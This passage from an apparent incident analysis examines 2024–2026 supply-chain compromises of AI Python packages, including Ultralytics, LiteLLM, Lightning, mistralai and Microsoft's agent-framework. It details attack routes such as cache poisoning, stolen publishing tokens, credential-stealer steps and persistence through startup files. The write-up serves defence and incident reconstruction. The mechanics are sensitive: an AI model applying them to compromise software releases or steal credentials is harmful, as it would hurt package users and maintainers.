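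Sources disagree about how the first two versions reached PyPI. TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware* says somebody broke into the project's account and uploaded them. Nesbitt writes that the release workflow uploaded them with a stored token. PyPI says they came through the project's GitHub Actions workflow and "not by an API token".

The attestations support PyPI's explanation. Each file in the first two releases had a valid attestation identifying the project's repository and workflow as its origin. Woodruff, who helped investigate the attack, found that these details matched the trusted publisher that Ultralytics had registered with PyPI. An intruder who had only logged in to the PyPI account could not have produced these attestations.

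Nesbitt's account of the cache poisoning otherwise agrees with PyPI's. A stored token played a part only in the uploads of 7 December. The first pair of uploads shows that removing stored tokens is not enough if an attacker can alter what the publishing workflow builds, and the 7 December pair shows that trusted publishing offers little protection while an old token still works.

Woodruff's list of stolen secrets suggests that the attacker already had the PyPI token on 4 December. If so, they could have uploaded the miner directly that evening, and why they used the cache instead remains unexplained. They may not have realised that the token still worked, or may have wanted a release that looked normal.

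### What the attestations revealed

Investigators knew from the attestations that the first two releases came from the project's own workflow, so the malicious code had to be in the repository already or enter during the build. The miner was not in the source code on GitHub, so it must have been added during the build. The attestations also recorded the exact version of the source and a signed time for each release. Woodruff used these to check whether the theory of a poisoned cache fit the attacker's activity on GitHub.

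In the second pair of malicious releases, version 8.3.45 had no attestations, and no activity in the repository matched its release. PyPI concluded from this that the attacker had bypassed the workflow and used a token.

Jocher's security advisory called the incident a sophisticated attack that "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Woodruff objected that the attacker had bypassed nothing, since the workflow had produced valid attestations and PyPI had verified them. He also considered the attack unsophisticated, because it combined a ready-made script with a type of flaw that had been public since at least 2021. PyPI then stated that the attacker had not used a security flaw in PyPI. *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* (Gooding, 2024) describes this statement as a refutation of Ultralytics's claim.

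None of this protected users during installation. PyPI's analysis describes checks by installation tools as a future step. Even a tool that checked attestations would have accepted 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, because their attestations were genuine. Khan had predicted this in his May post, where he pointed out that users can inspect the workflow file named in an attestation but not the cache that the workflow used.

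An attestation check could have stopped the second pair of malicious releases, but only if the tool kept a record that earlier releases of `ultralytics` had attestations and treated a new release without them as a warning sign. Rejecting every package without attestations was not practical, because PyPI had introduced them only the month before, and Gooding reports that 9% of the 360 most-downloaded packages offered them for their latest release.

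### Clues to the attacker's identity

The public evidence links the attack to accounts but does not identify a person. Ultralytics traced `openimbot`'s activity to a connection from Hong Kong, which is little evidence of the attacker's nationality or employer because people can route their traffic through other countries. The account had a real history of contributions to other projects, and Wiz thought someone might have taken it over. ReversingLabs noted that the account had been inactive from late August until the attack, but cautioned that this did not prove a takeover.

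The choice of a miner suggests a financial motive. The methods do little to identify the attacker, since Khan's demonstration code was available to anyone. A better-resourced attacker could have used the same vulnerability to deliver a different program.

### Repairs, and the same weakness elsewhere

In version 8.3.48, Ultralytics reorganised its publishing workflow into separate jobs for checking, building, publishing and sending notifications, according to the release notes in *pypi ultralytics 8.3.48*. This separation can keep code that runs during the build from having the right to publish. A poisoned cache could still alter the package, because the publishing job uploads whatever the build job gives it. Nesbitt therefore recommends that neither job restore a cache.

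PyPI proposed two changes of its own. The first would deal with API tokens that projects no longer use after adopting trusted publishing. This proved tricky because trusted publishing does not work on every platform and some projects need both methods. Gooding reports that contributors were discussing conditions such as how long a token had gone unused. The second change would warn maintainers who restrict their release workflow to a protected GitHub environment but forget to make PyPI check for it. PyPI noticed this problem during the investigation, though it had not affected the attack.

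In *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* (2026), Khan described finding the same combination of branch-name injection and cache poisoning in the repository of Angular, a web framework. The vulnerable workflow had a read-only token and used no secrets, so the injection looked harmless until he considered the cache. Nesbitt's 2026 scan flagged more than a thousand Python projects that had both the privileged trigger and an exposed cache. In May 2026, attackers used that combination against packages from Mistral AI and Guardrails AI.

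## The two LiteLLM compromises of 2026 and what they exposed

Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026. On 24 March, they uploaded two malicious versions with a stolen PyPI token. LiteLLM then adopted trusted publishing and rebuilt its release process, but on 21 October an attacker took control of the new process and published a third malicious version. The Ultralytics attacker had used the same two methods in the opposite order, publishing first through the project's own workflow and then with a leftover token.

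### Why a LiteLLM machine holds so many keys

AI providers accept requests in different formats, and LiteLLM translates between them. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* describes it as a Python library and proxy server that lets programs call more than 100 language models using OpenAI's format. A researcher can call the library from a script, or a team can run the proxy, also called the gateway, on a shared server. The gateway receives an application's request, translates it for the provider of the requested model, adds the team's key for that provider and sends it on.

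The gateway therefore needs a working key for every provider the team uses. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* (2026), an analysis of flaws that let ordinary users become administrators, lists the credentials an intruder would find there. Provider keys in the configuration file or environment variables are in plain text. Those in the gateway's database are encrypted, but the decryption secret is on the same machine, so encryption does little against malware running there. The machine also holds the database login and the gateway's master key, which gives administrator rights.

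In an incident report dated 18 March 2026, six days before the first attack, LiteLLM described a bug that could copy users' API keys in plain text into the gateway's spending logs and into monitoring tools.

When LiteLLM is installed as a transitive dependency of an AI agent framework or similar tool, there may be no gateway, and the attacker finds whatever the user keeps on the machine.

### From a security scanner to a publishing token

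The March attack began with Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities, which many projects run in their CI workflows. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) gives the sequence of events.

On 19 March, attackers with stolen credentials published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also moved 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's main GitHub action to malicious code. Workflows that used those labels then ran the attackers' code, which searched the CI machine's memory for secrets, as the script at Ultralytics had done, and encrypted what it found. If the code couldn't reach the attackers' server, it used the victim's own GitHub token to create a public repository and uploaded the stolen data there.

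The group, which calls itself TeamPCP, then used the stolen credentials to reach more projects. From 20 March, it spread a worm through npm, the main index for JavaScript packages. On each infected machine, the worm looked for publishing tokens, identified the packages they could publish and released infected versions. On 22 March, the worm's server was also distributing a script that wiped systems whose time zone and language settings marked them as Iranian. A day later, the attackers altered tools from Checkmarx, another security company.

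LiteLLM's pipeline ran on CircleCI and used Trivy for its security scan. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company, named three weaknesses in the pipeline. It did not pin Trivy to a specific version, so a scan could fetch the malicious release. All its steps shared one environment. That environment also held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and elsewhere, which Trivy could read but did not need.

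The malicious Trivy release appeared five days before the malicious LiteLLM releases. A stored PyPI token can remain valid that long, but a trusted-publishing token would have expired.

In its first statement, *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM said it suspected that someone had broken into a maintainer's PyPI account. PyPI and the official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), attribute the uploads to an API token exposed through Trivy. LiteLLM found no malicious code in the main branch of its repository, which is consistent with a direct upload to PyPI.

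Analysts disagree about whether the attackers were looking for AI companies. Kiran Raj of the security company Endor Labs, quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, said the group had deliberately chosen tools that run alongside valuable credentials. Trend Micro found that the campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure and reached LiteLLM through its developer tools. Both could be right if the group collected every token the scanner exposed and then picked the most useful ones.

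### Versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8

The attackers uploaded 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 about 13 minutes later. Both contained the same credential stealer. In 1.82.7, it was in the module that runs the gateway, and 1.82.8 kept that copy and added the startup hook described earlier.

Sources disagree about what triggered the malware, which affects who needs to replace their keys. PyPI's *Incident Report* says it ran on installation, and OSV says it ran when a program imported any part of the package. Datadog Security Labs examined the files and found that the malicious code in version 1.82.7 was only in the gateway module. If so, a script that used 1.82.7 only as a library might never have run the stealer. Datadog still advises owners not to assume a machine is safe unless they can prove the code never ran.

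Once started, the stealer worked through these steps:

1. It collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud and database credentials, command histories, cryptocurrency wallets and secrets from CI systems.
2. It encrypted the collection with a fresh key, then encrypted that key with the attackers' public key, so that only the holder of the matching private key could read the data.
3. It sent the result to a domain whose name imitated LiteLLM's.
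4. It installed a background service, disguised as a system monitor, that kept asking another server for programs to run.
5. If it found a usable access token for Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines, it tried to start privileged programs on the other machines in the group.

Because of the fourth step, uninstalling LiteLLM did not clean an infected machine. The fifth step allowed one careless installation to expose an entire computing cluster.

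### The fault that exposed the attack

The startup hook contained a mistake. It launched the stealer in a new Python process, which triggered the hook again and launched another. The number of processes grew exponentially until the machine ran out of resources, a failure known as a fork bomb.

This happened to Callum McMahon of FutureSearch while he was testing an add-on for the code editor Cursor, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. FutureSearch opened a public issue on LiteLLM's GitHub at 11:48. Version 1.82.7 did not have this fault because it had no startup hook. The attackers had added the hook to reach more machines, but it led to the attack's discovery within about an hour.

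The attackers then tried to suppress the warning. At about 12:44, automated accounts flooded the issue with comments, and somebody closed it using a maintainer's compromised GitHub account. A thread about the compromise had started on the discussion site Hacker News eight minutes earlier. Users also sent PyPI 13 reports through its malware-reporting button.

### Reconciling the exposure windows and download counts

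Reported lengths of the March exposure window range from 40 minutes to about three hours. The longest comes from Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026), which says PyPI quarantined the package, blocking further downloads, at 13:38. The table also includes the period that LiteLLM told its users to check.

| Source | Period given | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | about 40 minutes | first upload to quarantine |
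| PyPI | 2 h 32 min | upload to quarantine |
| Integrity360 | 2 h 59 min, if counted from 10:39 | first upload to quarantine |
| LiteLLM | 5 h 21 min | the period in which users should check their installations |

The 40-minute figure does not fit the other evidence. It would put the quarantine at about 11:19, before FutureSearch had opened its issue. According to PyPI, the first malware report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and the quarantine followed 1 hour 12 minutes after that. With the upload at 10:39, the first report came at 11:58, ten minutes after the GitHub issue, and the quarantine at about 13:11. PyPI imposed the quarantine, so its figure is the best available, although the gap of nearly half an hour between its time and Integrity360's is unexplained.

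The length of the window also helps explain why reported download counts range from 46,996 to over 119,000. The higher number is PyPI's count for the whole window, or about 780 downloads a minute. At that rate, the two versions would have reached 46,996 downloads in about an hour, so the lower number looks like a count over a shorter window. Both numbers are file downloads. PyPI compared its total with LiteLLM's usual traffic and estimated that 40–50% of installations were unpinned.

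TechRadar's *Top LLM PyPl package compromised to steal user details* mentions claims that as many as 500,000 people downloaded the malicious versions, but says the true number is unknown. The 500,000 figure is hard to defend because PyPI recorded less than a quarter as many downloads.

Three days later, on 27 March, the attackers published two malicious versions of `telnyx`, a package for telephone services. Their code ran at import and fetched a second program hidden inside a sound file. This program encrypted stolen data with the same public key as the LiteLLM malware. A copycat could have reused the public key but could not have read the stolen data without the private key, so the same people were almost certainly behind both attacks. PyPI automatically quarantined `telnyx` after 3 hours 42 minutes, because its system gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers.

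### Mercor and the 153 GB archive

Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a breach after the March attack, and Meta paused its work with the company. Extortionists claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of data from Mercor, but they had a reason to exaggerate. Meta's pause does not show that the thieves obtained its data, since a customer may stop work while it investigates.

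If the 4-terabyte claim is true, the LiteLLM malware probably did not collect most of the data itself, because it was built to gather keys and small files. Someone would have had to log in to Mercor's systems with stolen credentials to download that much data.

In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed 153 GB of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security. Another security company, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack had exposed nearly 2,500 organisations. The two figures corroborate each other only if the two security companies used different data.

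The archive is stronger evidence of theft than a download count because it holds data taken from victims' machines. The malware had encrypted that data, so a readable copy presumably came from someone with the attackers' private key. A company's domain might appear in the archive because one of its own machines ran the malware, or because a supplier's machine held a login for one of its systems, so its presence does not prove that anyone broke into the company. SOCRadar (2026) puts the exposure at more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 files from CI systems, which suggests that automated jobs were an important source of the stolen data.

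### How an old key opened the new release process

After March, LiteLLM replaced its credentials and stopped storing a PyPI token in its pipeline. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, releases then went through a private repository and trusted publishing, the company signed its container images, and only an account tied to one office laptop could publish.

On 21 October, someone nevertheless used the GitHub accounts of three engineers to publish version 1.107.0. LiteLLM's first explanation, written the same day, was that the attacker had taken the engineers' access tokens from logs. The company had found an unfamiliar user account on an internal LiteLLM gateway that was reachable from the internet. It had also seen the coding tool Claude Code include a user's GitHub token in its responses in certain situations, so a gateway that logged responses could have stored the token. LiteLLM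 suspected the attacker had entered the gateway through a recently fixed vulnerability.

Two days later, the company replaced this explanation. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced the theft to a master key that the company had published in May. LiteLLM added a notice to the first report saying that some of its assumptions had been inaccurate or incomplete, and named the later analysis as authoritative.

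The key belonged to an experimental LiteLLM platform for running AI agents. On 27 May, somebody at the company added a configuration file containing it to a public repository. The team noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but "key revocation did not occur for the master key", according to the analysis quoted in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). The key kept working for four and a half months.

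The company had given the platform an unrestricted personal token belonging to an owner of its GitHub organisation so that the platform's agents could submit code changes. A dedicated account with access to a few repositories would have been enough. On 10 October, the attacker logged in to the platform with the master key, copied the token and gained owner's rights over all of LiteLLM's repositories. They then added CI workflows that sent out secrets, including the tokens of two more engineers.

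Earlier in the week of the attack, the company had also temporarily relaxed its publishing rule, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release between them, so that it could deliver bug fixes to customers every day. Such a rule is meant to require two people, but GitHub enforces it by account, and the attacker held tokens for three accounts. It is unclear whether the stricter rule would have stopped the attacker, since an organisation's owner can often change such rules.

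With the owner's token, the attacker turned off the protection on a branch and replaced the release workflow. The new workflow took its source code from `Berri-AI/litellm`, a repository whose name differs from the genuine `BerriAI/litellm` by one hyphen. The attacker approved the release through the second account and used the third to delete the workflow's records, which left investigators with fewer logs. LiteLLM's pipeline signed the malicious package, although the official source code for 1.107.0 on GitHub was clean. The container image's build records named the lookalike repository, so a careful reader could have spotted the substitution.

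The table gives the main events, with times in UTC. The exact times on 21 October come from TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), except the earlier of the two quarantine times, which comes from Wiz.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM publishes the master key by mistake |
| 10 October | the attacker uses it to copy an owner's GitHub token |
| Early in the week of 19 October | LiteLLM relaxes its approval rule |
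| 21 October, 11:39 | the pipeline publishes 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | malicious container images appear |
| 13:20 or 13:23 | PyPI stops offering 1.107.0 |
| 13:51 | the images become unavailable from GitHub's registry |
| 14:20 | Docker Hub stops offering the malicious image under the affected labels |

Several security companies detected the malware within six minutes of publication, far sooner than anyone reported the March releases. People could still install it from PyPI for about 1 hour 40 minutes, because detection doesn't block installs until PyPI acts on it.

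### Container images and startup files

Many organisations run the gateway from a Docker image, which bundles a program with everything it needs. In March, LiteLLM's official image was safe because the company had pinned the packages that went into it. In October, however, the hijacked pipeline built the official images. The attacker's image was available as `v1.107.0` and also under the labels `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`, which normally move to newer releases. A team that restarted its gateway with one of these three labels could therefore receive the malware without asking for a new version. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise registry were unaffected.

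The attacker added files to the directory where Python keeps installed packages, without changing LiteLLM's own code. The files included a startup hook and a module called `sitecustomize`. Python looks for this module every time it starts, which gave the malware a second way to run. Python's planned phase-out of executable lines in `.pth` files does not affect this second method.

People could trigger the malware while checking for it, because the usual way to see which version of a package is installed is to run pip, which is a Python program. LiteLLM told users to delete the malicious files from the command line before starting Python or pip, and preferably to rebuild the whole environment.

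Like its predecessor in March, the malware included a separate loader, which checked a file on GitHub once an hour for the address of a program to download. The security company Socket found that file empty on 21 October, but the attacker could have added an address later. The stealer also tried to read provider keys from the gateway's database. Socket cautioned that this showed the attacker's intention but did not prove that the attempt had succeeded anywhere.

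LiteLLM said it would revoke every token for its internal systems and its suppliers' platforms. On 23 October it replaced the key it used to sign container images, and it later stopped using a stored signing key.

### From downloads to harm

Wiz found that PyPI users had downloaded 1.107.0 about 49,000 times. Martin reported that the attack was believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but a download count cannot establish that, as the `torchtriton` case showed. The startup hooks in 1.82.8 and 1.107.0 make it more likely that an installed copy ran, though. The PyPI figure also leaves out everyone who received the malware in a container image.

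Better evidence comes from people who watched the stolen credentials being used. Wiz saw the October attacker testing Amazon logins taken from CI machines and Kubernetes clusters, apparently to run AI models at the victims' expense. In a few cases, the attacker went on to list the account's users, roles and access keys. These observations prove that some thefts succeeded, but they give only a minimum number because a security company can see only part of the world's cloud accounts.

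Confirmed breaches, such as Mercor's, are even firmer evidence, but a breach is confirmed only if the company discovers the theft, traces it to the package and discloses it. If somebody used a laboratory's stolen key to copy a model, the only evidence might be in the laboratory's own storage logs, and the published totals would omit the loss unless the laboratory disclosed it.

A malicious package can also cause harm long after it is removed. Keys stolen in March, like LiteLLM's own forgotten master key, may have remained usable for months if the machine's owner never learned that LiteLLM was installed.

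## Hijacked Lightning, Mistral AI and Microsoft packages in 2026

Attackers hijacked several AI packages besides LiteLLM on PyPI in 2026. On 30 April, they published two malicious versions of `lightning`, a framework for training neural networks. In May, a self-spreading campaign reached `mistralai`, which programs use to call Mistral AI's models, and `guardrails-ai`, a toolkit for checking the inputs and outputs of language models. On 17 November, someone published two malicious versions of `agent-framework`, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents.

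These were all release hijacks, but it is harder to establish how the attackers obtained the right to publish in each case.

### Lightning versions that the project never released

PyTorch Lightning handles the repetitive parts of training a PyTorch model, such as running the training loop on several graphics cards. The project publishes several packages from one repository. The umbrella package, `lightning`, depends on `pytorch-lightning` and `lightning-fabric`, but neither of those requires the umbrella package. Costa, in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, an analysis for the security company Safety, puts its downloads at over 11 million a month.

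The attacker built versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 from the project's current development code and changed or added only four files. The previous official release was three months old, so the new versions also contained legitimate changes to 28 files. Anyone comparing either version with that release would have had to find the malicious changes among the legitimate ones.

The malware ran when a program imported `lightning`:

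1. A short block near the top of the package's main module started a background task before the rest of Lightning had loaded.
2. That task ran a small Python script, which downloaded Bun, a program for running JavaScript.
3. Bun ran an 11-megabyte JavaScript file that came with the package and was written to be hard to read.
4. The JavaScript looked for npm publishing tokens, GitHub tokens, keys for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and secrets in those clouds' storage services for passwords and keys.

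Costa found these functions by examining the code without running it. Other researchers ran the malware on isolated machines and reported that it also searched for cryptocurrency wallets, VPN settings and command histories.

Records on PyPI and GitHub suggest that the attacker did not use Lightning's release workflow. That workflow normally uploads all three packages within about five seconds, and GitHub shows a matching release and version label. Versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 had neither on GitHub, and `lightning` was the only one of the three packages to receive new versions. The upload also came from a machine running Python 3.14.3, whereas the January release used 3.9.25.

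Lightning's workflow published with a long-lived API token instead of trusted publishing, so a stolen token is a plausible explanation. But Costa cautions that the evidence does not prove it. An attacker who had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account or computer could have left the same traces. A token restricted to `lightning` would explain why the other packages were not compromised, but the attacker may have chosen the umbrella package to reach more people.

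Events on GitHub suggest the attacker had more than a PyPI token. After a user reported the malware there, a security researcher opened a second issue to draw attention to it. An account called `pl-ghost`, whose profile named the company, closed that issue within about a minute and posted a meme telling the developer to be silent. The LiteLLM attackers had tried to suppress a warning in a similar way five weeks earlier. A PyPI token gives no access to GitHub, so if the attacker controlled `pl-ghost`, they must have had a second credential. They might have found both credentials on one maintainer's computer.

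A person seems to have managed the attack, rather than an automated worm alone. Version 2.6.3 removed the debugging messages in 2.6.2 and hid the output of the programs it started. Costa interprets these changes as someone adjusting the malware by hand within about an hour of the first upload.

It is unclear how long the malicious versions were available. The Machine Herald (2026), a news site whose byline names an AI model, reports that the maintainers quarantined them within 42 minutes. That figure may be right, but it needs a better source, because the same article says that the attackers compromised Lightning's release pipeline, which conflicts with the evidence above. Costa says only that PyPI quarantined the releases "within hours".

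Lightning confirmed in its advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), that the two versions contained code for stealing credentials. When it last updated the advisory on 12 May, it was still investigating the cause. It had replaced all the credentials used in its release process, and it told users to return to version 2.6.1 and replace any secrets the malware could have reached.

OSV files this advisory under `pytorch-lightning`, although Costa found no malicious release of that package. GCVE's *MAL-2026-3201* (2026) correctly names `lightning`. A security scanner that used only the OSV record would look for the wrong package.

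### How malicious TanStack packages carried valid attestations

TanStack is a collection of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 of its npm packages, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. The article attributes the attack to TeamPCP, the group behind the March LiteLLM compromise. The wider campaign, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, affected more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI that day.

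The malware was a worm, meaning it could spread without further instructions. It searched more than 100 locations for credentials and installed itself in developer tools such as the code editor VS Code and the coding assistant Claude Code. It then used the stolen credentials to publish infected versions of the same maintainers' other packages.

Security Affairs' *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* reports that the malware spread through trusted release pipelines and produced valid attestations at SLSA Level 3. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a scale for how well a build process resists tampering and records where a file came from. At Level 3, the project's own build steps should not be able to reach the keys that sign this record, the attestation, so they would find it hard to forge.

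Once the attackers' code could influence a genuine release job, the normal signing process would sign the malware along with the rest of the package. The attestation would correctly name the project's workflow as the package's origin, so the attackers did not need to forge anything. The Ultralytics attacker had obtained valid attestations on the same principle.

In the Ultralytics attack, someone had to prepare and trigger each release. A worm like the one in the TanStack attack can spread faster. Once it reaches a project's release pipeline, it can publish signed copies of itself before any maintainer has looked at them.

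### Whether a workflow published mistralai 2.4.6

According to some accounts of the May campaign, attackers reached Mistral AI's and Guardrails AI's Python packages through a privileged workflow and a poisoned cache, but Mistral's own findings suggest a different route.

According to Mistral AI's GitHub advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), the repository has no version tag, commit or workflow run for `mistralai` 2.4.6. The last genuine version was 2.4.5. The project normally used trusted publishing, but according to the advisory the malicious upload bypassed it. Cache poisoning should have left a workflow run, because it changes what a genuine workflow builds.

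A missing run is not conclusive, because an intruder with enough rights can delete the records, as the LiteLLM attacker did in October. But Mistral (2026) also said in its main advisory that it had found an infected developer device and no effect on its wider infrastructure. The attackers therefore most likely stole a credential from that device and used it to upload the file directly.

The security company Root may not disagree, although it says the release came through the project's "official publish path". By this it probably means only that the file appeared under Mistral's genuine project name, since it contrasts the release with a package with a lookalike name. Root says the release was consistent with a stolen maintainer credential or token.

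GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026) provides only weak evidence that someone used a stolen account to publish `mistralai` 2.4.6. One entry's title mentions a PyPI account takeover, but the text below it describes an attack on npm charting packages a week later.

If the attackers did upload the file directly, they used a credential outside the workflow that still had permission to publish, as happened at Ultralytics. Mistral has not said whether the credential was a token or a maintainer's login.

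There is less evidence for `guardrails-ai` 0.10.1. LiteLLM lists Guardrails AI among the campaign's victims in a notice telling its own users that the Mistral attack had not affected them. That listing doesn't establish how the attackers got in, because the campaign used at least two routes, the release pipeline at TanStack and apparently a developer's device at Mistral. A poisoned cache may still explain the `guardrails-ai` compromise, even though that explanation does not fit `mistralai`.

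The malicious code in `mistralai` ran when a program imported the package on Linux. It downloaded a second program and ran it in the background to collect credentials. This program was called `transformers.pyz`, which resembles the name of Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library. According to Tom's Hardware, the malware avoided systems set to Russian. The article notes that criminal malware often does this and that this behavior does not identify the attackers.

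Root dates the upload to about 00:05 UTC on 12 May, and Mistral says the release was removed between 03:00 and 04:00, so it was available for about three to four hours. PyPI then quarantined the whole `mistralai` project, so people couldn't install the clean versions either.

The worm also published nine malicious versions of three Mistral packages on npm. According to GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026), they became available at 22:45 UTC on 11 May, more than an hour before the Python version. The npm versions did nothing because their installation script referred to a file missing from the package. Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May.

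### What the campaign took from OpenAI

TanStack's malicious packages also reached OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026), the malware affected two employees' devices on its corporate network. The attackers then gained access to some of the internal source code repositories those employees could use.

OpenAI said the attackers took only "limited credential material" from those repositories and no other information or code. It found no evidence that they had reached user data or production systems, altered its software, or used the stolen credentials to gain further access. The company had hired an outside firm to help investigate, but OpenAI itself wrote the public account.

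The affected repositories contained the certificates with which OpenAI signs its applications for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. Computers use these certificates to check that a program comes from OpenAI, so somebody who obtained one could try to pass off malware as an OpenAI app. The company found no sign of this, but it replaced the certificates and required macOS users to update their apps by 12 June.

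After an earlier incident involving Axios, a JavaScript library for web requests, OpenAI had begun adding a cooldown to its package installers' settings, but the two devices had not yet received it. The company said the new configuration would have prevented the download. It was also adding software to check where packages came from, but that would have been a weaker defence here because the malicious packages had valid attestations.

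The most worrying detail for a laboratory is that the attackers reached internal code repositories from ordinary staff devices. The malware searched for credentials. Whether it could also have copied source code depends on what those two employees were allowed to read, which OpenAI has not described in detail.

The attackers did use other credentials from the same campaign. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security incidents, reports that someone used credentials stolen through TanStack to publish a malicious version of Nx Console, a VS Code extension, on 18 May. That extension led to a breach of GitHub. SANS calls this the campaign's first publicly confirmed multi-stage operation. By the end of that week, several security companies were also reporting that the worm's source code was on GitHub and that modified copies were in use. Similar code in later attacks is therefore weak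 evidence of who carried them out.

### Microsoft's agent-framework, hijacked twice in 33 minutes

Attackers had already published a malicious build of Microsoft's `durabletask` package on PyPI in May. On 5 June, someone used the same contributor account as in the May attack to put malicious files in a Microsoft code repository, according to the security company StepSecurity. StepSecurity concluded that either Microsoft had not fully replaced the contributor's credentials or the worm had stolen them again.

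The attack on `agent-framework` came on 17 November. Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, gives the upload times as 20:35 UTC for version 1.26.1 and 21:08 for 1.26.2. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* adds that PyPI quarantined the first version after 31 minutes, that the second appeared two minutes later, and that PyPI removed it after about eight minutes. Together, these figures give the following sequence:

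| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:35 | the attacker uploads 1.26.1 |
| about 21:06 | PyPI quarantines 1.26.1 |
| 21:08 | the attacker uploads 1.26.2 |
| about 21:16 | PyPI removes 1.26.2 |

At least one malicious version was available for about 39 minutes in total. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* gives roughly 45 minutes, with both versions gone by about 21:20. Rounding could explain the difference.

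The second upload shows that an attacker can still publish after PyPI quarantines a release. PyPI had removed the file, but whatever login, token or workflow the attacker was using still worked. Someone also had to block that access to end the attack.

Both versions ran the malware through a startup hook. They required the genuine core package, version 1.26.0, and the framework still worked normally. In the second release, the attacker restored Microsoft's original code in the package's main file and renamed the startup hook, which made the change harder to spot.

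The malware copied environment variables whose names suggested they held secrets, read the environments of up to 300 other running programs, and searched for login files belonging to Azure (Microsoft's cloud), Git, Docker and Hugging Face, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework*.

The malware also tried to obtain new temporary credentials, as the October LiteLLM malware had done on cloud machines. Version 1.26.1 requested Azure tokens, and 1.26.2 also requested identity tokens from GitHub Actions. Replacing stored passwords does not cancel tokens already issued, so StepSecurity advised owners to review the permissions of the identities those tokens represent.

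It is unclear how often this worked. StepSecurity said the code only attempted the requests and nobody had confirmed that any service issued a token. According to KBY Technologies, the security company JFrog found that one request to Microsoft's build service was malformed and would have failed. A token already stored in the build job's environment variables could still have leaked.

The attacker collected the data through a free service for receiving test web requests, as the Ultralytics attacker had done. JFrog found the address returning errors because it had received too many requests, so the attacker may have missed some victims' data.

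TechRadar estimated about 150 downloads of the malicious versions, based on the package's average of 287 an hour. That figure matches only the first 31 minutes. The same rate over both windows gives about 190. Both estimates are rough, because traffic varies during the day and some users would have pinned an older version. TechRadar's article opens by saying the attack spread malware to hundreds of thousands of developers, which is far more than either estimate and closer to the package's total monthly downloads.

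Microsoft first told the news site The Register that it had made some repositories private while it investigated malicious content. The Register suggested that someone had gained access to an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation, but KBY Technologies notes that nobody else has confirmed this.

On 25 November, Microsoft reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026) that both uploads were unauthorised and that the malicious code was in the published packages, not in the repository. Microsoft's other Agent Framework packages for Python were unaffected, as were versions up to 1.26.0. Taylor told anyone who had installed a malicious version to treat the machine as compromised, replace every credential it could reach and rebuild it from a clean image.

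Taylor did not say how the attacker got permission to publish. The repository was still offline, and Microsoft would restore it only once it was confident that this was safe. This suggests the company had not yet ruled out a problem on GitHub, although it had found no malicious code in the repository. GitHub's advisory did not link the attack to any known campaign, according to ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales*.

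### Comparing the three cases

The table leaves out `guardrails-ai`, because its entry route remains uncertain.

| Package | Malicious versions and date | Likely entry route | Trigger | Exposure window | Owner's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lightning` | 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, 30 April | direct upload with a valid credential | import | 42 minutes on weak evidence, otherwise "within hours" | still investigating on 12 May |
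| `mistralai` | 2.4.6, 12 May | direct upload, probably with a credential from a developer's device | import, on Linux | 3 to 4 hours | infected developer device |
| `agent-framework` | 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, 17 November | unknown | any start of Python | about 39 minutes | none by 25 November |

The windows were short compared with the 12 hours that the first malicious Ultralytics release was available, perhaps partly because security companies now scan new releases within minutes. But the table includes only attacks that somebody noticed. A quieter hijack might have a much longer window, or might never have been discovered.

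The malware in all three packages was built to steal credentials, including some that could help an attacker publish more software. The malware in `lightning` looked for npm tokens, and that in `agent-framework` searched the login files of both npm and pip. Credentials stolen in one hijack can make the next possible, as the theft through Trivy did for LiteLLM.

The TanStack attackers used the project's own release pipeline, a route that is missing from the table. In the three Python cases, as at Ultralytics, the malicious code was in the files on PyPI but not in the projects' source code on GitHub.

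## Lookalike machine-learning packages

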